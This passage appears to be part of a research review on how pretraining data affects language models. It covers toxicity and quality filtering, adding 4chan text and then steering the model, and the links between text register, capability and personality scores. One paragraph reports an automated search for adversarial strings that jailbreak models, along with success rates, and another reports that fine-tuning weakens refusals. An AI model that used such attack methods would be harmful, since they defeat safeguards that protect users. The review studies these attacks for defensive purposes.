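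Filtering also made models worse at recognising toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activations. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) examined this trade-off more fully, as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used a version of C4 without the word-list filter and removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model to identify offensive text in four test sets. To test generation, they had each model continue prompts likely to elicit toxic or biased text. The table shows the average percentage change from a model trained on all the data.

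| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxicity recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 |

The loss of recognition was concentrated in the harder tests, though it looks small beside the fall in toxic generation. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 per cent. On the last round of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6 per cent. The heavily filtered model could still recognise plain abuse but had more trouble with disguised abuse, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

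### Why better text made ruder models

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter like the one Google used for its PaLM model. The filter keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Training on the filtered text raised toxic generation by 7 to 11 per cent, though one might expect it to make a model more polite.

In both collections that Longpre and colleagues studied, the toxic documents scored higher for quality than the non-toxic ones, most likely because quality is distinct from politeness. Books are the clearest case, since a novel can be well edited and still contain swearing, threats and sex. In the Pile, a collection assembled from 22 sources, books had high quality scores and also the most profanity. Leaving books out of the Pile cut toxic generation by 6.2 per cent, whereas leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2 per cent. A filter that treats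 both as examples of good writing therefore favours two registers with opposite effects on toxic generation.

A quality filter can also raise the proportion of toxic text by removing harmless text at a higher rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied two quality filters to web text that mentioned known people. One, trained to prefer the kind of page that Reddit users link to, removed 45 per cent of all sentences but only 31 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The flagged sentences' share of the text therefore rose by about a quarter.

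Neither point fully explains the result, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also raised toxic generation, by 9.7 per cent. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single quality score could not account for this. The size of the effect is uncertain because they trained each model only once and report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4. With the other set as the baseline, the increases caused by the quality filter are only 3 to 6 per cent.

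### Who else the filters remove

A classifier that mistakes a topic or a dialect for rudeness will remove harmless text by or about particular groups. Welbl and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well their models predicted text by or about different groups. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered text did worse on sentences about the women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions most for that group. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

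The same errors distort the measurement of toxicity. Human raters judged most of the strongly filtered models' high-scoring output harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the most filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Perspective also rated the unfiltered model's continuations of African-American English tweets as toxic more often than its continuations of the other tweets, while human raters found almost no difference.

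Newer filters share the problem. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. Three native speakers also read examples of the dialect that remained in C4. They thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker and 29 per cent were unsuitable for a model to produce. The examples included rap lyrics and social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. A model that learns the dialect from such text may well write a caricature of it.

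One classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested also removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, 0.9 per cent compared with 0.3 per cent. Among the Western women whose mentions it and similar filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The filters were partly working as intended, but they also left fewer mentions of women in the data.

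### Adding 4chan

In the study by Longpre and colleagues, removing the least toxic documents from the training data produced the model that recognised toxicity best. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that devised speaker vectors) deliberately added abusive forum text to clean data. They reasoned that later training can suppress toxicity more precisely if the model has a clear internal representation of it.

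Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. At each step, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

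Li and colleagues measured the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If v(i) is the direction of concept i, written as a vector of length one, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j.

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The higher the entanglement between two concepts, the more an edit to one also changes the other. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless one.

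Some entanglement is unavoidable. For N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

With three concepts on a flat sheet, for example, this gives 0.5, the value when the three lines are evenly spaced at 60 degrees. But the formula also allows for uneven crowding, so one concept may have plenty of room while two others nearly coincide.

To see what determines which concepts get room in a model, Li and colleagues trained a four-dimensional transformer, a tiny version of the type of network used in modern language models. Its training text came from three artificial sources. Each produced sequences of the same four symbols according to its own rules, which gave the model 12 features to represent. Li and colleagues varied how rare one source was and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the source was very rare, its features were more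 entangled than the rest. As it became more common, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. That average is well above the theoretical minimum of 0.43, so even common features were far from ideally spaced.

By analogy, a language model trained on a cleaned corpus, where toxic text is rare, would store toxicity in a direction shared with something else. A toy experiment with four symbols cannot show that this happens, so Li and colleagues then trained language models.

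The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4. To this they added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, known for racism and abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. Keeping the amount of clean text constant meant that no model could be worse because it was trained on less of it.

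General ability barely changed with the share of 4chan text in the training data. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent, rose from 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text to 32.8 per cent at a 20 per cent share, then fell to 31.4 per cent at a 25 per cent share. The ability to label text as toxic improved steadily as the share grew.

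Li and colleagues then used probes to study the models' activations. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations, and high accuracy suggests that the model represents the concept clearly. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, which matters more because a researcher needs only a few good heads to steer a model.

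Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list included "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". A model trained on an antisemitic board can be expected to associate the last two words with abuse. Steering it away from toxicity might therefore also make it reluctant to mention Jewish people at all, much as the filters made models worse at writing about minorities, but the study did not test for this.

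### Steering the model away from toxicity

Their main method of detoxification was inference-time intervention, also called activation steering. It changes the model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. The researcher first uses probes to find the heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text, and the direction that separates the two in each head. At every token, the program then shifts the output of those heads:

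new activation = old activation − α × v.

Here v points towards toxicity and α sets the steering strength. Li and colleagues steered the best 30 attention heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. Later work on persona vectors uses similar shifts for character traits.

Before steering, the models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20 per cent, as one would expect from the chatbots trained on Reddit. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose from 0 to 10 per cent, then began to rise, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues did not establish why too much 4chan text made steering less effective.

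The table compares the clean model with the 10 per cent model. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, the set of web snippets that Welbl and colleagues used. Loss is the average of −log p on ordinary web text, so a higher figure means a worse language model.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: web prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: web prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
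|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

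In every row but the first, the model trained on 4chan text was the less toxic of the two. Even a polite instruction in the prompt reversed their order.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods that label each training text as toxic or harmless and then prompt the finished model for the harmless kind. These methods reduced toxicity to 19–22 on ToxiGen but only to 28–30 on the web prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a related method works in fine-tuning. A model trained on toxic Reddit replies was less abusive in later use if the training prompts had explicitly asked for abuse.

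According to Li and colleagues, the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data and weakly steered was less toxic than every alternative and also had the lowest loss. Their figures do not quite support this, because on the web prompts the clean model with strong steering was less toxic, at 13.3 against 20.1, though its loss was higher. Stronger steering also gave the 4chan model little advantage over the clean model on these prompts. With medium steering it scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 13.3 at 2.88. The lowest toxicity scores in the table come from a model whose perplexity had risen from about 14 to 25, a large decline in how well it predicts text.

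The advantage was much larger on ToxiGen at every steering strength. But Li and colleagues had also trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may have made steering work unusually well there.

Preference optimisation gives better evidence, because it needs no probes and is a normal part of making an assistant. On the web prompts, it lowered the clean model's score only from 31.2 to 29.7. It cut the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 13.0 and left its loss at 2.73. This is as good as the clean model's result under strong steering, with far less damage. Instruction tuning showed the same tendency, but the two models' scores ended up only about two points apart.

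Li and colleagues also tested resistance to attack by running an automatic search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests with the clean model and 82 per cent with the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be chance.

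### How far the result reaches

A 10 per cent share may not suit other models. Olmo-1B was trained on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, roughly a thousandth of the amount used for recent open models, so a large model's training data may contain plenty of abuse even after heavy filtering. If the number of examples matters rather than their share, adding more might do nothing. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

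Every toxicity score in the study came from Perspective. Welbl and colleagues had found that its high scores are least reliable for strongly detoxified models, the ones of most interest here. Human ratings would show whether the steered models had become polite or had only stopped using words that Perspective scores as toxic.

The study is also limited by its use of a single 4chan board, which combines abuse with particular politics, slang and targets. Milder rudeness from a site like Reddit might have less effect. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models had picked up the board's opinions along with its insults. If the models had, steering against toxicity could make them polite without changing those opinions.

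In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a different behaviour. They scored web documents for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then taught each model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8 per cent.

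Adding harmful material back in a different register worked better than leaving it out. Maini and colleagues had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages as lessons, podcasts and conversations. The caption of an old postcard showing a lynching, for example, became a conversation between a parent and a child about why people had done it. Compliance fell to 33.6 per cent with these rewritten pages, then to 25.1 per cent when they added examples of refusals, and to 20.0 per cent with texts explaining why certain acts are wrong. These additions changed the content as well as the register, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that a model can learn about abuse from text that is not itself abusive in tone.

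Filtering does seem to work for some other purposes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it could keep specialised and dangerous knowledge out of a model, and that the knowledge was hard to put back. They found no such consistent resistance in models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered data. They suspect that the results differ because one kind of filtering targeted knowledge and the other targeted tendencies. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, whereas a dangerous technical fact appears in few documents and a model cannot easily work it out from the rest.

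*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without medical text could still identify it almost as well as other models. It attributes this to the models only having to notice that the material is unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to spot this way because its words are mostly familiar from harmless contexts. For example, a model would have seen every word of "I think you're an idiot" in polite text.

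Whether to filter therefore depends partly on what happens after pretraining. BabyLM is a competition to train small models on at most 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) explains that the organisers released a cleaned corpus after models trained on the old one produced hate speech. Many of these models get little further training, so their output would stay close to the text they were trained on. Developers of larger models can correct a model's manner after pretraining, but some also filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unwanted content before pretraining, then training a separate version of the model on safety and training the final model to imitate that version's behaviour.

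## Models trained on one kind of writing at a time

Training a separate model on each register and comparing the results shows the effect of a register more directly than filtering for toxicity or quality, which changes the proportions of many registers at once. Two recent studies come close to this. One compared how well the models answered test questions, and the other gave them a personality questionnaire.

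### Sorting the web by register

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, took their text from the English part of HPLT, an open collection of web pages. They chose a version with duplicates removed over the more thoroughly cleaned one because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than of others.

An automatic classifier assigns register labels to HPLT documents. Its developers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on web pages already labelled by register. The classifier estimates a separate probability for each label and assigns every label that reaches 0.4. There are nine main registers, divided into 25 subregisters. A page that explains why bread goes stale and then gives instructions for freezing it might score 0.5 for informational description and 0.7 for how-to, and so receive both labels. Myntti and colleagues call such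 a page a hybrid. Some pages receive no label because none reaches 0.4.

The classifier can use any clue on the page, including the subject, whereas Biber's method counts a fixed list of grammatical features. "Preheat" and "tablespoon" are good evidence of a recipe, so the how-to pages used to train a model will contain a lot about cooking as well as a lot of imperatives.

### Which registers made capable models

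Myntti and colleagues trained one model on each of the nine main registers, two subregisters and one hybrid. All the models had 1.71 billion parameters and the same design, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens. Speech and lyrics had too little text to reach that total without heavy repetition, so the speech model went through its text about three times and the lyrics model about five times.

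They then gave the models nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Guessing would score about 31 per cent on average. The table gives the average accuracy at the end of training for each model and for another trained on a random sample of the whole collection.

| Training text | Typical content | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How-to and informational hybrid | Pages with both labels | 46.5 |
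| Random sample of all registers | Everything | 45.7 |
| Description (subregister) | Accounts of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7 |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 44.1 |
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 43.7 |
| Discussion | Forums | 43.1 |
| Speech | Interviews, speeches | 42.2 |
| News (subregister) | News articles | 41.8 |
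| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 35.8 |

No register except the hybrid did as well as the random sample. The low score for lyrics is unsurprising, because knowing verse doesn't help with any of the tests.

The news model's result is harder to explain. News is edited prose about real events, yet the news model finished below those trained on forum threads and interviews. It also scored 2.3 points below the narrative model, although the narrative register includes news. It did better than the narrative model on MMLU, whose subjects include politics and business, and on the harder of two sets of science exam questions, but worse on the other seven tests. Several of those tests cover everyday matters that reporters seldom have to explain, such as how to handle an object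 or what someone will do next.

Models trained on opinion writing did much better than Myntti and colleagues had expected. They were among the strongest on common-sense questions, social situations and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Opinion writing also improved models trained on mixtures of registers, which the researchers built by adding one register at a time in equal parts.

| Mixture | Accuracy (%) |
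|---|---|
| Hybrid, how-to and description | 46.6 |
| The same with opinion | 47.5 |
| The same with opinion and narrative | 47.2 |
| The same with opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4 |
| The same with opinion, narrative, discussion and speech | 46.5 |

The models trained on the two best mixtures also scored higher than the 46.6 of a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection. Every mixture contained 100 billion tokens, so adding one register left less room for the others. Adding discussion text may have lowered the score only because it displaced more useful text. Myntti and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

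Each model's performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The how-to model was among the best at physical common sense and at choosing how a passage continues, but among the worst on MMLU. The informational model led on MMLU and on science questions but was mediocre or worse elsewhere. The narrative model did well on social situations but scored barely above chance on the harder science questions. Some of these differences probably arise because a model's training text covers the same subjects as the test. HellaSwag, which tests passage continuation, takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Myntti and colleagues also warn that test questions may have leaked onto web pages of a particular register, which would inflate the scores of the model trained on it.

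None of the tests measured a trait of character. The questions about social situations come closest, but they test whether a model knows how people usually feel and act. A model could know that a considerate guest offers to help and still answer its user rudely. The results may matter for character indirectly, because developers often choose pretraining text by scores like these. A developer who followed this ranking would include more descriptions and instructions and fewer forum threads and interviews, which would presumably move the text towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension. Myntti and colleagues did not examine whether users would notice.

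### Eleven variants of one model

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, measured personality. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on parts of the Pile, leaving out subsets with known copyright problems, such as OpenSubtitles. They made 11 variants, each trained on 68,551,839 tokens of new text, the size of their smallest source, Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Meta had pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so each variant saw about one new token for every 220,000 old ones.

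Nine of the 11 variants combined two or three sources. GPT-5 suggested combinations to suit roles such as "Business Advisor", and Wang and colleagues reviewed them. The role names don't reliably describe the training text. The sources for the "Patent Strategist", for instance, were court opinions and philosophy papers, with no patents among them.

The personality test was the Machine Personality Inventory, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues adapted from questionnaires for people (*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022). Each item presents a statement, such as "You love to help others", and five options, from A ("Very Accurate") to E ("Very Inaccurate"). A scores 5 and E scores 1 if agreement indicates the trait being measured. The scoring is reversed if agreement indicates the opposite, as "You have difficulty imagining things" does for openness. These are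 the average scores for the base model and eight of the variants.

| New training text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Gutenberg books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Gutenberg books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
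| Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
| Scientific preprints, mathematics exercises | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Medical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Medical papers, research grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |

Wang and colleagues' tables give little support to their claims that exposure to a kind of text gives a model a stable personality and that there is a causal link between the language of the text and the model's traits. They also propose "Personality Engineering", in which developers would choose pretraining text to produce a desired profile.

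### Scores near the middle of the scale

All 55 trait scores for the variants lie between 2.75 and 3.46. A program that chose among the five options at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The base model's averages run from 3.07 to 3.33, and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44.

Jiang and colleagues say that a model shows an evident personality only if its answers for a trait are consistently high or consistently low. None of the 11 variants meets this standard. A person's answers to the statements for one trait typically have a standard deviation of about 1, and some of the variants come close to that. The one trained on court opinions has standard deviations of about 1.1, but its averages are near 3, so its answers cluster around the middle of the scale.

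A model can also get a trait score without taking any notice of the statements. Suppose it always answers B. It then scores 4 on every statement that indicates the trait and 2 on every statement that indicates the opposite. If a share p of the statements are of the first kind, its average is

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

With 60 per cent of such statements, the model would score 3.2 and look slightly above average on the trait. Something similar probably happened with BART, an older model that Jiang and colleagues tested. Its scores ran from 2.92 for agreeableness to 3.62 for neuroticism, a wider range than Wang's variants covered on any single trait. But its standard deviations were the largest possible for those averages, which means it chose only the two extreme options. Answering "Very Accurate" to everything would produce this pattern. If continued pretraining changes a model's bias towards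 a certain letter, the model's trait scores will change too.

Base models seem particularly unsuited to questionnaires. GPT-Neo, another base model, scored 4.04 for openness on a 120-item version of the inventory and 3.19 on a version with about a thousand items, while its conscientiousness score rose from 2.46 to 3.27. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that base models' scores varied more under repeated prompting than those of instruction-tuned models on five of six traits. Wang and colleagues had a reason to use a base model, since instruction tuning might have masked the effect of the new text, but this choice made their measurement less reliable.

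A standard error shows roughly how much the scores could vary by chance. Wang and colleagues used the thousand-item version. Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of items per trait, but an even split would be about 200. The typical standard deviation in Wang's table is 1.3, which gives

standard error = 1.3 / √200 ≈ 0.09.

The standard error of the difference between two variants is √2 times that of a single variant, or about 0.13. Two variants would therefore have to differ by about 0.25 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The highest and lowest of the 11 variants on extraversion differ by 0.25.

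If the 11 variants were identical, chance alone would give their scores on each trait a standard deviation of about 0.09. The actual spread of the whole group can be compared with this figure.

| Trait | Lowest variant | Highest variant | Standard deviation across variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.77 | 3.27 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.93 | 3.46 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 2.91 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
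| Agreeableness | 2.86 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 2.75 | 3.15 | 0.12 |

For extraversion and agreeableness, the variants differ no more than identical models would. Openness and conscientiousness vary more than chance would easily explain, so some of those differences are probably real, although they may reflect a preference for certain letters rather than a personality. This estimate is rough because the items may not be evenly split and some may have gone unanswered, either of which would make the errors larger. But every variant was given the same statements, so comparing their answers item by item might reveal differences that don't show up in the averages.

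Extraversion fell in all 11 variants, from 3.33 to an average of 3.03, whether the new text was novels, emails or court opinions. This is the most consistent change in the table, and it has little to do with register. Further training on any text may lower the score, or the base model's score may have been high by chance.

### From grammar to personality

To explain the trait scores, Wang and colleagues measured five features of the language in a 200,000-token sample of each variant's training text. They expected each feature to predict a particular trait. For example, they thought text full of commands would teach a model to write assertively and so make it seem extraverted. Their tables give the values for all 11 variants, which is enough to calculate the correlations.

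| Measure of the text | Expected effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative ratio: share of sentences that are commands | Higher extraversion | −0.32 |
| Type-token ratio: number of different words divided by number of words | Higher openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Higher conscientiousness | 0.34 |
| Sentiment variance: how much sentences differ in positive or negative tone | Higher neuroticism | −0.32 |
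| Detachment index: third-person pronouns minus first- and second-person ones, as a share of all tokens | Lower agreeableness | −0.09 |

With only 11 variants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of these comes close. Three of the five have the opposite sign to what Wang and colleagues expected. The other two have the expected sign, but the correlation for agreeableness is practically zero, and the one for sentence length falls to about 0.13 when the variant trained on medical papers and Wikipedia is left out.

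The least supported claim is the one in Wang and colleagues' introduction that imperative frequency drives extraversion. The text with by far the highest imperative ratio, 0.121, produced a variant that scored 2.99 on extraversion, below the average for the group. The two variants with the highest extraversion, at 3.16, had ratios of only 0.024 and 0.009. Even without the extreme case, the correlation between imperative ratio and extraversion is negative, at −0.37 among the other ten variants.

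These figures show that the study offers no evidence for the effects it describes, but grammar could still have an effect. Random error in the trait scores would weaken any real correlation, and if the differences in extraversion are mostly error, nothing could correlate strongly with them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that commands did not raise extraversion as expected, and they explain the exceptions by combining measures. They attribute the mathematics variant's relatively high agreeableness to personal pronouns, as in the academic "we denote". The Stack Exchange and GitHub variant's training text also had many personal pronouns, but that variant scored low on agreeableness. They attribute the low score to the frustrated and corrective tone of technical forums, which shows up as high sentiment variance. However, the training text for the emails, Stack Exchange and Hacker News variant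 had slightly more personal pronouns by the same index and almost as much sentiment variance, and that variant scored 3.08 for agreeableness, the third highest of the 11.

Their explanation of conscientiousness has a similar problem. They suggest that long sentences raise conscientiousness only when the vocabulary is repetitive, but the most conscientious variant, which was trained on medical papers and Wikipedia, had the second most varied vocabulary. With five measures and 11 variants, some combination of measures will usually fit a few cases, so this kind of explanation needs testing on new ones.

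Some of the measures also may not describe register well. Gutenberg's books score as the most detached text in the set, ahead of court opinions, because novels are full of "he" and "she". The detachment index also counts "it" as impersonal, although Biber found that "it" is common in involved language such as conversation. The high imperative ratio of the mathematics text probably comes from computer-generated exercises and has little to do with how mathematicians write. Wang and colleagues describe one of the text's two sources as mathematics papers, but in the Pile this source consists of such exercises, many of which begin with words like "Solve" or "Calculate".

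Topic and register also vary together throughout the study. Court opinions differ from Stack Exchange posts in grammar, but they are also about law rather than software. Even if the two variants had clearly different personalities, the comparison could not show whether topic or register caused the difference. All the variants also come from one base model, so another might respond differently, as Wang and colleagues note.

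Wang and colleagues also tested the variants on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, and here too the new text had little of the expected effect. The variant trained on court opinions answered 70.2 per cent of MMLU's law questions correctly, compared with 73.9 per cent for the base model. The variant trained on Gutenberg books scored highest on the law questions in MMLU-Pro. They also report correlations of 0.43 and 0.48 between extraversion and accuracy in two areas of MMLU-Pro. These correlations are also too weak to be significant with so few models, and they rely on the same doubtful extraversion scores.

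### Earlier attempts to trace traits to text

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) had already looked for a link between training text and personality in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*. They used one classifier to score both the models' output and the text the models had learned from. The classifier rated how well a label such as "extraversion" or "introversion" fit a sentence, and they converted the result to a score from 1 to 5. They had to apply it to sentences or short paragraphs because it rated most whole documents as close to neutral.

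The clearest comparison involved GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a collection of web pages called WebText. Karra and colleagues generated one set of text from the model without a prompt and another by asking it to continue statements from a personality questionnaire. They then measured how far the distribution of trait scores in each set was from that of WebText.

| Trait | GPT-2 without a prompt | GPT-2 continuing questionnaire statements |
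|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Emotional stability | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Openness | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Without a prompt, GPT-2 wrote text with almost the same scores as its training data, as expected from next-token training. Prompting it with a questionnaire statement changed the scores considerably. Karra and colleagues think the prompted text is a better guide to the model's personality, because most of WebText is factual and expresses little character. But a prompt such as "I don't talk a lot" largely determines what follows, so the scores may reflect the statement more than the model.

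Transformer-XL was trained only on Wikipedia articles, so it provides a small test of how an encyclopedia affects these scores. The classifier rated extraversion as the most prominent trait in the articles and conscientiousness as the least. The order was almost reversed in the model's answers, where the median score was 3.43 for extraversion and 3.96 for conscientiousness. Extraversion is an odd top trait for an encyclopedia, which suggests that the classifier was responding to something other than sociability.

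In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) had GPT-2 and BERT complete statements such as "I am ___ the life of the party" with a word from "never" to "always". All the resulting trait scores were within 26 percentile points of the human median. Caron and Srivastava took this as a sign that the pretraining text reflected the personalities of the general population, but they did not examine the text, and they point out that a model may give an answer simply because the word is common. Putting another questionnaire statement before the one to be completed shifted the scores, usually in the direction that the added statement implied.

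In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead chose training text by the personality of its writers. They fine-tuned models on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' Big Five scores, then used those models to steer the writing of 100,000 short dialogues. In each dialogue, one speaker had a high or low level of a single trait. Because the posts all came from one site, their register probably varied less than in Wang's study, while the writers' personalities varied more.

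Training an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on the dialogues for a high level of a trait raised its average score on a 120-item questionnaire from 3.2 to 4.4. Training it on those for a low level instead lowered the score to 2.0. Each change is more than twice as large as any difference between Wang's variants, so a questionnaire can detect a large change in a model. But the test prompt also named the trait and the level the model should show. Given such instructions without this training, the original model averaged 4.5 and 2.1. The questionnaire results therefore show little about what the training text added.

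### News and encyclopedias

News and encyclopedia articles make up a large part of the edited text that models learn from. There is no good evidence that training on news makes a model sound brisk and impersonal, or that training on an encyclopedia makes it sound neutral or pedantic, though both effects are easy to imagine. Myntti and colleagues trained models on both kinds of text but tested only their knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured personality but used no news articles, since the Hacker News text in their study comes from a forum.

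They did use Wikipedia in two mixtures, and each can be compared with a similar variant without it. One comparison is between Gutenberg books alone and Gutenberg books with Wikipedia. The other is between medical papers with grant abstracts and medical papers with Wikipedia. The table shows how much higher or lower each trait score was with Wikipedia.

| Trait | Books | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|
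| Openness | −0.24 | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.26 | +0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.23 | +0.03 |
| Agreeableness | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | +0.31 | +0.12 |

The two columns show little sign that the encyclopedia's register had a consistent effect on personality. Openness and conscientiousness fell in one comparison and rose in the other, by amounts close to or above what chance would explain. Only neuroticism clearly rose in both, which is not an effect one would expect from an encyclopedia. The comparisons don't isolate register, because adding Wikipedia also displaced some of the other text and changed the range of subjects.

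The evidence about rudeness is slightly better. Longpre and colleagues found that leaving Wikipedia out of the Pile made a model's output more toxic. But Wikipedia differs from the rest of the Pile in both subject matter and style, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of register either.

To do that, a researcher would have to keep the topic constant, for example by having a model write up each fact in a set twice, once as a news report and once as an encyclopedia entry. The researcher would then continue pretraining two copies of the same base model, one on each version, and a third copy on a plain list of the facts, to show what further training does by itself. The researcher would count Biber's features in the output to confirm that the registers had carried over. Readers who did not know which model was which could then judge the models' answers to ordinary questions, such as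 why bread goes stale. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the judgements vary by chance, which neither Myntti's study nor Wang's can show.

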